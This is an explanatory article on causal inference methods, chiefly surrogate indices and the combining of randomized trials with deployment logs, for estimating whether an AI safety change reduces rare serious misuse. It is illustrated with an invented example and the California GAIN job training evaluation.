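# Estimating whether an AI safety change reduces rare serious misuse: surrogate indices and the combination of trials with deployment logs

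## Why the effect on a rare harm is hard to measure

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running classifiers that scan conversations for signs of misuse. When a company changes a safeguard, it wants to know whether the change reduces serious misuse, in which someone uses the model to do grave harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computer network. This is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. Confirmed cases are so rare that a short experiment may contain none. The company's records of ordinary use do contain cases, but they come from a period when the company chose which accounts got the safeguard instead of assigning it at random.

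Economists have worked on a similar problem, in which the outcome is delayed rather than rare. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) study a California job training program whose long-term effect on employment took nine years to observe directly, and ask whether the first six quarters of data would have been enough to estimate it. Their methods largely carry over to serious misuse, because in both cases the experiment ends with little or no information about the outcome that matters, and other data has to supply it.

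### Rare events, rates and effects

Company reports show that enforcement is common but the gravest conduct is not. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation. Most concerned abuse imagery, and 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Reports and accounts are different units, so dividing one figure by the other does not give a rate. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity over twelve months and knew enough about to assess in detail. Of these, 54 had used AI to help them move deeper into a network they had already entered. Some grave harms are less scarce. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-exploitation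 reports for the first half of 2026.

Researchers have made progress on estimating how often rare events happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each test query, the probability that the model responds with an unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for making a toxic gas. The highest of these probabilities rise with the number of queries along a fairly regular curve, which the method extends from a small test to a large deployment. When the risk at 90,000 queries was forecast from 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) samples from a distorted version of a small model, in which unusual texts are common, and then reweights the samples to estimate how probable such texts are in the original model.

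Each method estimates a rate, but a company judging a safety change needs the difference between two rates, which is usually modest. A tenfold error is tolerable when predicting whether a behavior will appear in deployment at all, but it would hide the effect of a safeguard that prevents a fifth of the harm. Jones and colleagues also draw their test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and for misuse they consider adversaries who do not adapt. Real users who run into a stricter safeguard may rephrase, give up or move to another company's model. The change's effect on misuse includes these reactions, and sampling more from the model would not reveal them.

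Companies do publish before-and-after figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated from production traffic that a model update had cut undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. That figure measures what the model wrote but doesn't show how many users came to harm, the kind of outcome at issue here.

### What an effect is

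An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. *Challenges in Statistics*, a 2025 survey of open problems in the field, describes causal inference as the study of "what if" questions and distinguishes it from prediction because one of the two outcomes in every comparison is never observed.

Statisticians define the effect of a safety change using potential outcomes. For a single account, let W = 1 if it has the change and W = 0 if it does not, and let Y = 1 if it commits serious misuse and Y = 0 if it does not. The account has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the change and Y(0) without it. The effect on that account is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the change prevents misuse, 0 if it makes no difference, and +1 if it causes misuse. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same account, which is why *Causal Inference* (2025) calls causal inference,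 framed this way, a missing data problem.

Since individual effects are out of reach, the usual target is the average treatment effect,

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for an average over accounts. For a yes-or-no harm, τ is the rate of serious misuse if every account had the change, minus the rate if none did. The notation takes for granted that an account's behavior depends only on its own safeguard. A user with two accounts, one inside the change and one outside, can break that assumption by moving the misuse across.

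The average effect τ also depends on which population it is averaged over. Athey and colleagues define it for the people in the experiment. Chen and Ritzwoller (2023), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, mainly define it for the people in the observational records, noting that policymakers often care more about that population. A company deciding whether to extend a safeguard to everyone also cares more about that population, and the two averages can differ if it ran its experiment on an unusual set of accounts.

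Randomization is the standard way to estimate τ. If a coin toss decides which accounts get the change, the assignment is unrelated to what any account would do with or without the change. The accounts with the change then represent everyone's Y(1), the accounts without it represent everyone's Y(0), and the difference between the groups estimates τ with only chance error. *Challenges in Statistics* traces the method to the 1920s and 1930s and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration came to insist on it for approving drugs.

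### An invented example

The rest of the argument uses one set of made-up numbers. A company has 10 million accounts and has introduced a safety change on 2 million of them. A classifier scans conversations and adds a flag, written S, to those that may violate the company's rules. An account counts as flagged if it has at least one flag. Flags are common and quick to collect, but many fall on harmless conversations. Investigators also confirm cases of serious misuse, each of which belongs to one account. All rates are measured over the same length of time. The deployment logs contain the following data.

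| | With the change | Without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Flagged accounts | 52,000 (2.6%) | 144,000 (1.8%) |
| Harm cases among flagged accounts | 85 | 209 |
| Unflagged accounts | 1,948,000 | 7,856,000 |
| Harm cases among unflagged accounts | 19 | 79 |
| All harm cases | 104 | 288 |
| Harm cases per 100,000 accounts | 5.2 | 3.6 |

Flagged accounts make up about 2% of the total and produce 294 of the 392 cases, so flags are clearly associated with the harm. The company has also run a trial that randomly assigned 50,000 accounts to each arm. The share of accounts flagged was 2.0% in the arm without the change and 1.4% in the arm with it, which is 30% lower.

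In this example, the safeguard appears harmful in the logs because the company gave it first to accounts that already looked risky. Accounts with the safeguard commit serious misuse at a rate of 5.2 per 100,000, against 3.6 for the others, which is 44% more. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 15% to 81%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The flags are also consistent with riskier accounts getting the safeguard first, since it lowers the flag rate in the trial, yet in the logs the rate is 2.6% for accounts that have it and 1.8% for the others.

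An account's riskiness influences both whether it gets the safeguard and whether it later does harm. This is confounding, in which a common cause of two variables makes their association differ from the causal effect. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (Kawato, 2026) describes the same pattern in job training. Workers may enroll because their earnings prospects are poor, so simply comparing their later earnings with those of workers who didn't enroll makes the training look worse than it is.

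Some safeguards apply specifically to accounts that already look risky. OpenAI explains on a help page for its GPT-5.6 models that an account that makes many potentially risky cybersecurity or biology requests may temporarily face extra automated checks on every request, whatever the subject. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for software developers, describes thresholds of suspicious activity above which a user or an organization can temporarily lose access to certain models. An analyst who compared accounts under these measures with all other accounts would probably find more misuse in the first group even if the measures worked well.

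A short identity shows what has gone wrong:

E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1] + { E[Y(0) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 0] }

The left side is the raw gap in the logs, 1.6 cases per 100,000. The first term on the right is the effect of the change on the accounts that have it, and the term in braces is the gap that would have existed if no account had it. The logs contain only the sum of these two terms, and we can't separate them because different effects could produce the same table. If the change does nothing, the 2 million accounts that have it would have produced their 104 cases anyway, and the whole gap of 1.6 is due to prior risk. If the change halves the harm, the same accounts would have produced 208 cases without it, or 10.4 per 100,000, so they were already far riskier than the rest.

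Even with data from a billion accounts, the company would only know the 5.2 and the 3.6 more precisely, and both explanations would still fit. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the effect. Identification means that the stated assumptions, together with unlimited data, would determine a single value for the effect. It differs from precision, which concerns how much chance error remains in a finite sample.

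The usual remedy is to compare users who share the same recorded traits, which statisticians call covariates and write as X. If the company gave the change mainly to new accounts, for example, it can compare new accounts that received the change with new accounts that didn't, and do the same for old accounts. This doesn't correct for unrecorded traits, the most obvious being what a user intends to do with the model. This hidden intent, written U, affects flags and harm. It sometimes also affects who receives the safeguard, because the company's staff or systems react to signs of it that aren't logged.

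### How large a trial would have to be

A randomized trial that measured the harm itself would deal with hidden intent, but it would need a very large sample because the harm is rare. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect.

For rare events, power depends on the number of cases. Let m be the expected number of cases in the arm without the change, and suppose the change multiplies the rate by r, so that the other arm expects rm cases. The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts then has a standard error of about √(1/m + 1/(rm)). To reach 80% power, the true value of that logarithm must lie 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors away from zero. Squaring and solving for m gives

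m = 7.85 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)².

Suppose the change reduces serious misuse by 22.5%, the figure the first method below produces for this example. Then r = 0.775, and m is about 277 cases. At roughly 4 cases per 100,000 accounts, each arm of the trial needs about 7 million accounts, which is more than the company's total of 10 million allows.

A 30% fall in flags takes far fewer accounts to detect. With r = 0.7, the same formula gives 150 flagged accounts in the arm without the change, which requires about 7,500 accounts at a flag rate of 2%. The trial of 50,000 accounts per arm is therefore more than large enough for flags, with about 1,000 flagged accounts in one arm and 700 in the other. It is close to useless for the harm, because the expected number of cases in the arm without the change is only two. Even if a perfect safeguard left the other arm with no cases, the result would prove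 little, because an arm with two expected cases will have none by chance about one time in seven.

Even enrolling every user, with 5 million accounts in each arm, would give only about a two in three chance of detecting the 22.5% fall. Half of all users would also go without a safeguard that the company has some reason to believe in for the length of the trial. Detecting a change that halved the harm would take about 1.2 million accounts per arm, while detecting a 10% cut, which might still be well worth having, would take about 37 million.

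These figures depend heavily on how rare the harm is. In its mental health report, OpenAI calls conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare" and estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 150 per 100,000, nearly forty times the rate of serious misuse in the example. At that rate, a trial could detect a 22.5% fall with fewer than 200,000 accounts per arm. The methods in the following sections matter most for harms much rarer than this.

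### What each source of data contains

The company thus has a trial that compares the right groups but contains almost no cases of harm, and logs that contain hundreds of cases but distort the comparison. It may also have older logs from before the change.

| Source | Account traits (X) | Safety change (W) | Flags (S) | Serious misuse (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Yes | Yes, assigned at random | Yes | About two cases per arm |
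| Logs that record who had the change | Yes | Yes, not assigned at random | Yes | Yes |
| Logs that predate the change | Yes | No account had it | Yes | Yes |

An analyst can't use older logs to compare accounts with and without the change, but can use them to estimate how much likelier a flagged account is to do harm than an unflagged account with similar traits. Athey and colleagues build their method for data of roughly this form, in which the observational records contain the short-term measures and the final outcome but not the treatment. An analyst who relies on such records has to assume that the link between flags and harm stays the same once the change is in place.

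Newer logs contain both groups, so they also contain the distortion, which can be useful. Chance alone decides who has the change in the trial, whereas the company decides in the newer logs, so a discrepancy between how flags compare in the two sources is evidence about how the company chose. Chen and Ritzwoller treat the two kinds of records as separate models, each with its own key assumption. They show that in either model, combining a trial that lacks the final outcome with the matching records identifies the average effect if the assumptions hold.

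A company that has not yet run its trial can also change what data it will collect. Kawato starts from observational records that contain only a coarse proxy for the hidden trait, and proposes collecting both that proxy and a much more detailed measurement of the trait in the experiment. The analyst can then use the experimental data to learn how the proxy relates to the trait, and apply that relationship to the observational records.

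Every way of joining these sources needs an assumption that the data alone cannot fully check, and the methods differ mainly in which assumption they ask a company to accept. There are five broad answers:

1. Measure enough proxies, meaning quick and common signals such as flags, that the whole effect of the change on the harm passes through them, and use the logs to convert the trial's effect on the proxies into an effect on the harm.
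2. Use the trial's result on flags to correct the confounding in the newer logs, an approach that, as *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data* (2026) points out for one version of it, allows the change to affect the final outcome by routes that the short-term measures miss.
3. Find other recorded signals of users' hidden intent, and use them to remove the confounding that intent creates.
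4. Trust a proxy to the extent that, across many past experiments, the changes that moved the proxy also moved the harm.
5. Keep confirmed harm as the outcome that decides the question, and use proxies only to make the estimate of it more precise.

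## First answer: measure enough proxies to capture the whole effect

A trial does not need to record serious misuse if the safety change affects misuse only through behavior that the company already measures. The trial only has to measure how much the change shifts that behavior, and the company can use its logs to estimate how much harm goes with each kind of behavior. Medical statisticians call a measurement that can replace the real outcome in this way a surrogate.

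### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers often replace a rare or distant outcome with a common or quick one, so that a trial needs fewer patients or less time. They often justify this by saying that the two outcomes are closely correlated. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) set a stricter criterion, that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. To meet it, the surrogate must help predict the real outcome, and once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received must not improve our prediction of the real outcome's rate.

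Prentice worked through the case of breast cancer screening, with a diagnosis of advanced cancer as the surrogate for death from breast cancer. The surrogate works only if screened and unscreened women die of breast cancer at the same rate, both among those with an advanced diagnosis and among those without one. This makes "advanced" hard to define. The category must be broad enough that cancers outside it rarely kill, but narrow enough that cancers inside it are equally deadly in screened and unscreened women.

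A classifier's threshold poses the same difficulty. If the classifier flags only blatant conversations, much serious misuse will come from unflagged accounts, and the safety change may reduce that misuse without changing the flag rate. If it flags anything faintly suspicious, the flagged accounts will include both curious and dangerous users. The change could then deter the curious ones, leaving a smaller flagged group with a larger share of dangerous users.

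A surrogate's validity also depends on the treatment. Prentice notes that blood pressure readings may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which work by a different route. Likewise, flags might be adequate for comparing two versions of refusal training but not for judging an identity check at sign-up, which could keep dangerous people out while hardly changing the overall flag rate.

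### Three assumptions and a formula

Prentice's criterion concerns whether a treatment has any effect at all. Athey and colleagues use it to estimate how large the effect is, by combining a sample that records the treatment with another that records the outcome. Write E for the trial and O for the logs. They make three assumptions:

1. Random assignment: among trial accounts with the same traits X, who has the change is independent of potential flags and potential harm.
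2. Surrogacy: among trial accounts with the same flags and traits, who has the change is independent of the harm. In symbols, W ⊥ Y | S, X, E.
3. Comparability: accounts with the same flags and traits do harm at the same rate in the logs as in the trial.

The logs must also contain every combination of flags and traits that occurs in the trial. The surrogate index is the harm rate in the logs for each such combination:

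μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, O]

To see how the assumptions identify the effect, take the trial accounts with traits x and suppose that all of them had the change. Because assignment is random, the accounts that really have it represent the whole group:

E[Y(1) | X = x, E] = E[Y | W = 1, X = x, E]

We can compute the average on the right in two stages, first within each pattern of flags and then across patterns:

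E[Y | W = 1, X = x, E] = E{ E[Y | S, W = 1, X = x, E] | W = 1, X = x, E }

Surrogacy lets us drop W = 1 from the inner average, because accounts with the same flags and traits do equal harm in both arms. Comparability then lets us take the inner average from the logs instead of the trial, which makes it μ(S, x):

E[Y(1) | X = x, E] = E[μ(S, x) | W = 1, X = x, E]

The same steps with W = 0 give the harm rate without the change. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the traits of trial accounts gives

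τ = E{ E[μ(S, X) | W = 1, X, E] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0, X, E] | E }

An analyst gives each trial account the harm rate of similar accounts in the logs, then compares the two arms. If the index is linear, this amounts to multiplying the change's effect on each proxy by that proxy's regression coefficient and adding the results.

The logs are used only to estimate μ(s, x), which predicts harm from flags and traits. They don't need to record which accounts had the change, because under surrogacy that information would not improve the prediction. A company can therefore use logs from before the change, or pool accounts that had it with accounts that didn't.

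### The estimate for the invented example

The example has one proxy, the flag, and no recorded traits. Pooling the two columns of the logs gives 294 cases among 196,000 flagged accounts, or 150 per 100,000. The 9,804,000 unflagged accounts produced 98 cases, or 1 per 100,000. Applying these rates to the trial gives the predicted harm per 100,000 accounts in each arm:

Without the change: 0.020 × 150 + 0.980 × 1 = 3.98

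With the change: 0.014 × 150 + 0.986 × 1 = 3.09

The index falls by 0.89 cases per 100,000, or 22%. In the raw logs, however, serious misuse was 44% higher among accounts that had the change.

The estimate has a standard error of about 0.13. Most of it comes from chance differences in flags between the trial arms, which contribute 0.12. The limited number of harm cases in the logs contributes 0.05. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.63 to 1.15. A trial of the same size that counted serious misuse directly would have a standard error of about 3.8, nearly thirty times as large.

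This gain in precision comes from the assumptions. A flagged account in the example has only a 1 in 667 chance of committing serious misuse, so a direct count depends mostly on chance. The index reduces this noise by using an average in place of each account's actual outcome. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) derives the gain for a single dataset that records all the variables. The gain is proportional to the variation in the outcome that the surrogates don't explain, so assuming surrogacy can add the most precision when the surrogates predict the outcome poorly.

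Technology companies have seen the same thing in practice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. It warns that intervals from a surrogate index are often much narrower than those from the real outcome, especially when the proxies explain little of that outcome, and that these intervals don't account for confounding. In the example, flags explain about 0.1% of the variance in serious misuse. The standard error of 0.13 is correct if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't measure how far off the estimate would be if they didn't.

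### The surrogate score and the doubly robust estimator

An analyst can reach the same answer without predicting harm at all, by reweighting the cases in the logs. Athey and colleagues define the surrogate score as the probability that a trial account with given flags and traits is in the arm with the change:

ρ(s, x) = P(W = 1 | S = s, X = x, E)

Of the 1,700 flagged accounts in the example's trial, 700 have the change, so their score is 0.41. Unflagged accounts have a score of 0.50. A score below one half means that the change has made that kind of account less common. Let ρ(x) be the share of trial accounts with traits x that have the change, and let p_E(s, x) and p_O(s, x) be the shares of accounts with flags s and traits x in the trial and in the logs. Each account in the logs then gets the weight

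α(s, x) = [p_E(s, x) / p_O(s, x)] × [ρ(s, x) − ρ(x)] / [ρ(x)(1 − ρ(x))]

and the effect is the average of α(S, X) × Y over the logs. In the example, each of the 294 cases in flagged accounts counts as −0.306, and each of the 98 cases in unflagged accounts counts as +0.006. The total is −89.4 cases over 10 million accounts, which is again −0.89 per 100,000.

With many proxies and traits, an analyst has to estimate both the index and the weights with statistical models, and either model may be wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both. Let μ̂₁(X) and μ̂₀(X) be the average index that a model predicts for accounts with traits X in each arm. The estimator adds two averages:

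- over the trial, the average of μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + W[μ̂(S, X) − μ̂₁(X)]/ρ̂(X) − (1 − W)[μ̂(S, X) − μ̂₀(X)]/(1 − ρ̂(X));
- over the logs, the average of α̂(S, X)[Y − μ̂(S, X)].

The trial average is the difference in the index between the arms, adjusted for chance differences in traits. The log average corrects the index where it predicts badly. If the index is too low for some kind of account, the missed cases leave a positive remainder in the logs. The weight brings that remainder into the estimate to the extent that the change makes such accounts more or less common. With unlimited data, the result is right if either the models of harm or the models behind the weights are correct.

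Chen and Ritzwoller derived this form of the estimator, correcting an error in an early draft of *The Surrogate Index*. In their simulations, estimators of this type were substantially more accurate than simpler ones.

Double robustness protects against poor statistical models but not against a failure of surrogacy or comparability. Athey and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, all these estimators converge to the effect of the change on the index, whether or not those two assumptions hold. Agreement among the estimators is therefore not evidence that they have measured the effect on serious misuse.

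### Why these data cannot check the assumptions

To test surrogacy, an analyst would compare harm between trial accounts that have the same flags but are in different arms. This comparison can't be made because the trial has no usable record of harm, and the logs that the method requires don't show which accounts had the change. Testing comparability would also require harm data from the trial. Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in two datasets of this form could contradict the assumptions.

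The company in the example has newer logs that record which accounts had the change. Among flagged accounts, 163 per 100,000 did serious harm with the change and 145 without it. Among unflagged accounts, the rates were 0.98 with the change and 1.01 without it. Chance could easily explain both gaps, so the logs seem to support surrogacy.

Because the company chose which accounts got the change, the figures may not reveal a bypass effect, meaning an effect on the harm that does not pass through the measured proxies. Suppose such an effect makes flagged accounts less dangerous, but the company gave the change to accounts that were more dangerous to begin with. The two could cancel out and produce the same figures as if neither existed.

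### A test on California's job training program

The best evidence for the method comes from the California job training program, whose long-term effect is known. The program, Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. Evaluators randomly assigned people to the program or a control group and followed them for 36 quarters. In Riverside County, with 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in the control group, GAIN raised the average quarterly employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.

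Athey and colleagues then used Riverside as the trial and hid its long-term outcomes. The other three sites, Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, served as the logs. For the 13,725 people there, they kept the long-term outcomes and hid the treatment. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The naive estimate in the table is calculated by assuming that the effect seen so far will last for the full nine years. The last column shows a check of surrogacy using the hidden Riverside data, which measures how much treatment still predicts long-term employment among people with the same surrogates and background.

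| Quarters used | Naive estimate | Surrogate index | Doubly robust | Remaining link between treatment and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.117 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 0.108 | 0.065 | 0.073 | −0.004 |
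| 18 | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.075 | −0.007 |
| 24 | 0.085 | 0.064 | 0.072 | −0.005 |
| 30 | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.070 | −0.002 |

With six quarters of data, the index gives 0.061 and the doubly robust estimator gives 0.065, close to the true benchmark of 0.064. The naive estimate is 0.117, nearly twice the benchmark, because the program's effect was large at first and then faded. The naive estimate needs more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the benchmark. The index was also close for earnings, estimating $239 a quarter from six quarters of data, against a benchmark of $249.

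The surrogacy check shows the same pattern. With one quarter of surrogate data, treatment still predicts a 5.2-point difference in long-term employment, more than five standard errors from zero. With six quarters, the remaining difference is 0.4 points, about half a standard error.

The data fit the comparability assumption less well. With six quarters of surrogates, long-term employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among similar people at the other sites. With twelve quarters, the gap was 1.5 points, five standard errors from zero. The estimates were accurate even though this assumption failed.

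Flags will probably work less well. The California outcome was average employment over 36 quarters, so the first six quarters made up a sixth of it, whereas flags are not part of the serious misuse they are used to predict. The four California sites also ran versions of the same program for the same kind of people, but an AI company would have to use old logs to predict what happens under a safeguard that may not have existed when those logs were made.

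### How large the errors can be

If surrogacy fails while the other assumptions hold, the true effect differs from the estimate by

true effect − estimate = E{ [μ_E(S, 1, X) − μ_E(S, 0, X)] × ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / [ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))] | E }

where μ_E(s, w, x) is the harm rate among trial accounts with flags s, change status w and traits x. The first factor is the difference in harm between accounts with and without the change that have the same flags and traits. The second factor measures how little the flags reveal about which arm an account is in. It approaches zero if flags almost determine the arm, and in that case a failure of surrogacy does little damage.

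Flags on conversations are unlikely to provide this protection. In the example, the second factor is 0.97 for flagged accounts and almost 1 for unflagged ones, so nearly all of the difference in harm becomes error. About 98% of trial accounts are unflagged, so the estimate is very sensitive to what happens among them. The change could lead some users to do harm in ways the classifier misses. If the harm rate among unflagged accounts were then 0.9 per 100,000 higher with the change than without it, the true effect would be zero. In a trial with about 49,000 unflagged accounts per arm, that is a difference of less than half a case.

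If comparability fails while surrogacy holds, the error is

true effect − estimate = E{ [μ_E(S, X) − μ_O(S, X)] × [ρ(S, X) − ρ(X)] / [ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))] | E }

The first factor is how much the harm associated with the same flags and traits differs between the trial and the logs. A difference could arise if the company retrained its classifier between the two periods, or if the trial enrolled unusually cautious users. The second factor is far from zero only where the safety change makes a kind of account noticeably more or less common. So, as Athey and colleagues point out, comparability between the trial and the logs matters little when the change hardly affects the surrogates.

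With a single yes-or-no flag, the formula reduces to the effect on the flag rate multiplied by the error in the gap between flagged and unflagged accounts. If flagged accounts in the trial did harm at a rate of 100 per 100,000 instead of 150, the true fall would be 0.59 per 100,000 instead of 0.89. If both kinds of account were more dangerous in the trial by the same amount, the error would cancel out. This may be why the method worked in Riverside, where the comparability check measured a uniform difference between the sites.

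When both assumptions fail, the two errors add up. Athey and colleagues also derive worst-case bounds that apply when one of the assumptions is dropped, but these bounds are very wide for the job training data.

### Hidden intent in logs that predate the change

Surrogacy can fail even if the change has no bypass effect. Suppose that hidden intent leads some users both to write conversations that attract flags and to do serious harm, partly by routes that the flags do not record. In a causal diagram, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, this looks like

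safety change → flags ← hidden intent → harm

Flags in this diagram are a collider, a variable with two otherwise unrelated causes, which here are the change and the user's intent. The two causes become related when an analyst compares accounts with the same flag status. An account may have no flag because its user had no bad intent or because something else, such as the change, prevented the flag. Unflagged accounts with the change are therefore more likely to belong to people with bad intent than unflagged accounts without it.

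Hypothetical numbers that fit the example show the size of the problem. Suppose 40 of every 100,000 accounts belong to people with serious intent, and a tenth of those people commit serious misuse, which makes 4 cases. The classifier flags 30 of these 40 accounts and 1,970 of the others. Logs from before the change would then show 3 cases among 2,000 flagged accounts, or 150 per 100,000, and 1 case among 98,000 unflagged accounts, or about 1 per 100,000.

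Now suppose the change prevents 30% of the flags in both groups but does not stop anyone from doing harm. The flag rate falls from 2.0% to 1.4%, as it did in the trial, and the estimate from the index is a 22% fall in serious misuse, but there are still 4 cases. Of the 40 people with serious intent, 19 now go unflagged instead of 10, and the harm rate among unflagged accounts has risen from 1.0 to 1.9 per 100,000.

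Older logs do not help, even though no one in them had the change and the company's choices could not have distorted them. They correctly record how flags and harm are correlated. The error is assuming that a change that removes flags also removes the harm that used to accompany them. Comparability also fails, because half of the trial accounts have the change and none of the accounts in the logs do.

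*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) presents this diagram and two others in which the method fails. In one, a hidden trait affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome. In the other, the treatment affects the outcome directly. The paper's remedy for hidden traits relies on additional recorded variables that reflect those traits.

Sigerson and colleagues report that specialists at technology companies broadly expect such confounding to bias indices learned from ordinary usage data. People with more free time, for instance, both use a service more now and stay with it longer. They cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which a range of methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. Two of the companies nonetheless found that decisions based on such an index mostly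 agreed with decisions based on the long-term outcome. Agreement on decisions is a lower standard than estimating the size of an effect, and the companies seldom had enough long experiments to detect when an index failed.

### Several proxies and a library of tested indices

The method still works when intent is hidden if intent leads to harm only through behavior that the proxies record. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend using several proxies. For example, an educational program may raise earnings by improving mathematical, verbal and social skills, so testing only one of these would miss part of the effect. When the true surrogate can't be observed, using two noisy measurements of it will usually leave less bias than using one.

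Their advertising example is closest to the problem with flags. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were also more likely to buy. A misleading advertisement attracts clicks without creating interest in the product, so an index built on clicks alone would overestimate its sales. Adding the time visitors spend on the seller's website would reveal much of the difference between informative and misleading advertisements. An AI company could similarly record each flag's severity and subject, whether the user keeps trying after a refusal, and how far the model's answers go toward completing a dangerous task. A change that removed only mild flags would then move the index very little.

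Using more proxies requires more data. The logs in the example contain 294 cases among flagged accounts, so dividing those accounts into ten types would leave an average of about 30 cases per type. Finding accounts in the logs that match every account in the trial also becomes harder. Chen and Ritzwoller note this difficulty for studies with many covariates or short-term outcomes.

Liu and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing among sets of proxies when some may be invalid. It compares each candidate estimate with a benchmark that does not assume surrogacy, then selects the candidate with the smallest estimated error. In their simulations, the procedure balances bias and precision well at varying degrees of surrogacy failure. However, the benchmark requires data on the real outcome for at least some participants, and it must be precise enough to reveal a bad candidate. In the example,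 a benchmark from the trial would have a standard error of 3.8, too large to distinguish a fall of 0.89 from no effect.

Athey and colleagues concede that surrogacy may not be credible in any single application. They propose that researchers build a library of surrogate indices that records, for each of several studies, the smallest set of proxies that reproduced the long-term effect. If six quarters of employment data worked for many job training programs, analysts could use the same measure for the next program with more confidence. They have invited other researchers to contribute to a public library of this kind.

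Each entry in such a library needs a study in which the effect on the real outcome is known. For serious misuse at the rate in the example, that study would need about 7 million accounts per arm. A company could more easily test an index on more common harms, but it would have to assume that the index also works for rare ones. Sigerson and colleagues found general agreement that an index works well only for experiments of the same class, and that an index learned from changes to notifications could be badly misleading in an experiment on ranking.

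The assumptions can fail even where experiments are plentiful. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, report violations of both surrogacy and comparability in data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They doubt surrogacy partly because many changes stay in place and keep affecting users after the short measurement period ends, as a permanent safeguard would. They prefer to predict a new experiment's long-term effect directly from the effects in similar past experiments.

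### Designing the trial around the index

A company that accepts the assumptions can run a more efficient trial. Kawato (2026), in *Adaptive experiments with observational data*, works out which participants to recruit and how to assign them so that the surrogate index gives the most precise estimate. Let σ₁(x) and σ₀(x) be the standard deviation of the index among participants with traits x, with and without the treatment. The best share to assign to the treatment is

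p*(x) = σ₁(x) / [σ₁(x) + σ₀(x)]

and the best recruitment rate for each type of participant is its share of the target population multiplied by σ₁(x) + σ₀(x). The analyst then reweights the results to match the population. These rules put more participants where the index varies most and an average is therefore hardest to pin down.

In the example, the assignment rule would give the change to 46% of accounts, which is close to half, but recruitment could matter more. If the company flagged 8% of new accounts and 0.5% of old ones, and flags predicted harm equally well in both groups, the share of new accounts it recruited would be nearly four times the share of old ones.

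Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, so Kawato's procedure estimates them during the trial and adjusts recruitment and assignment as results arrive. It also produces confidence intervals that, unlike ordinary ones, stay valid however often the experimenter checks them, so the trial can stop as soon as the interval excludes zero.

Kawato tested the procedure on a simulated experiment with shopping coupons. After 5,000 participants, it reduced the variance of the estimated long-term effect by 13.1% compared with ordinary recruitment and equal assignment. Nearly all of the gain came from recruitment. The average number of participants before stopping fell from 2,062 to 1,846. Designing the experiment to measure immediate purchases precisely raised the variance of the long-term estimate by 9.8%. Similarly, a company that planned its trial solely to measure flags could get a less precise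 estimate of the effect on serious misuse if some kinds of flag predicted that misuse much better than others.

Kawato also used data on 854 households from a randomized study of an antipoverty program in Pakistan to illustrate how the rules would shape a new trial. Recruiting and assigning households according to their assets reduced the estimated variance from the trial by 8.2% on average. The design cannot reduce the error from the logs, which accounts for about a sixth of the variance in the invented example.

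The coupon simulation was built so that surrogacy and comparability hold, and the rule for stopping early relies on both. A trial that stops sooner also records fewer cases of serious misuse, so the company has even less direct evidence to check the index against.

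## Second answer: use the trial to correct the confounding in the logs

When the logs record which accounts had the safety change, an analyst can estimate its effect on flags from both the trial and the logs. In the example, the change lowers the flag rate by 0.6 percentage points in the trial, but in the logs the rate is 0.8 points higher among accounts with the change. If the trial and the logs cover the same kinds of accounts, the 1.4-point difference comes from how the company chose which accounts got the change.

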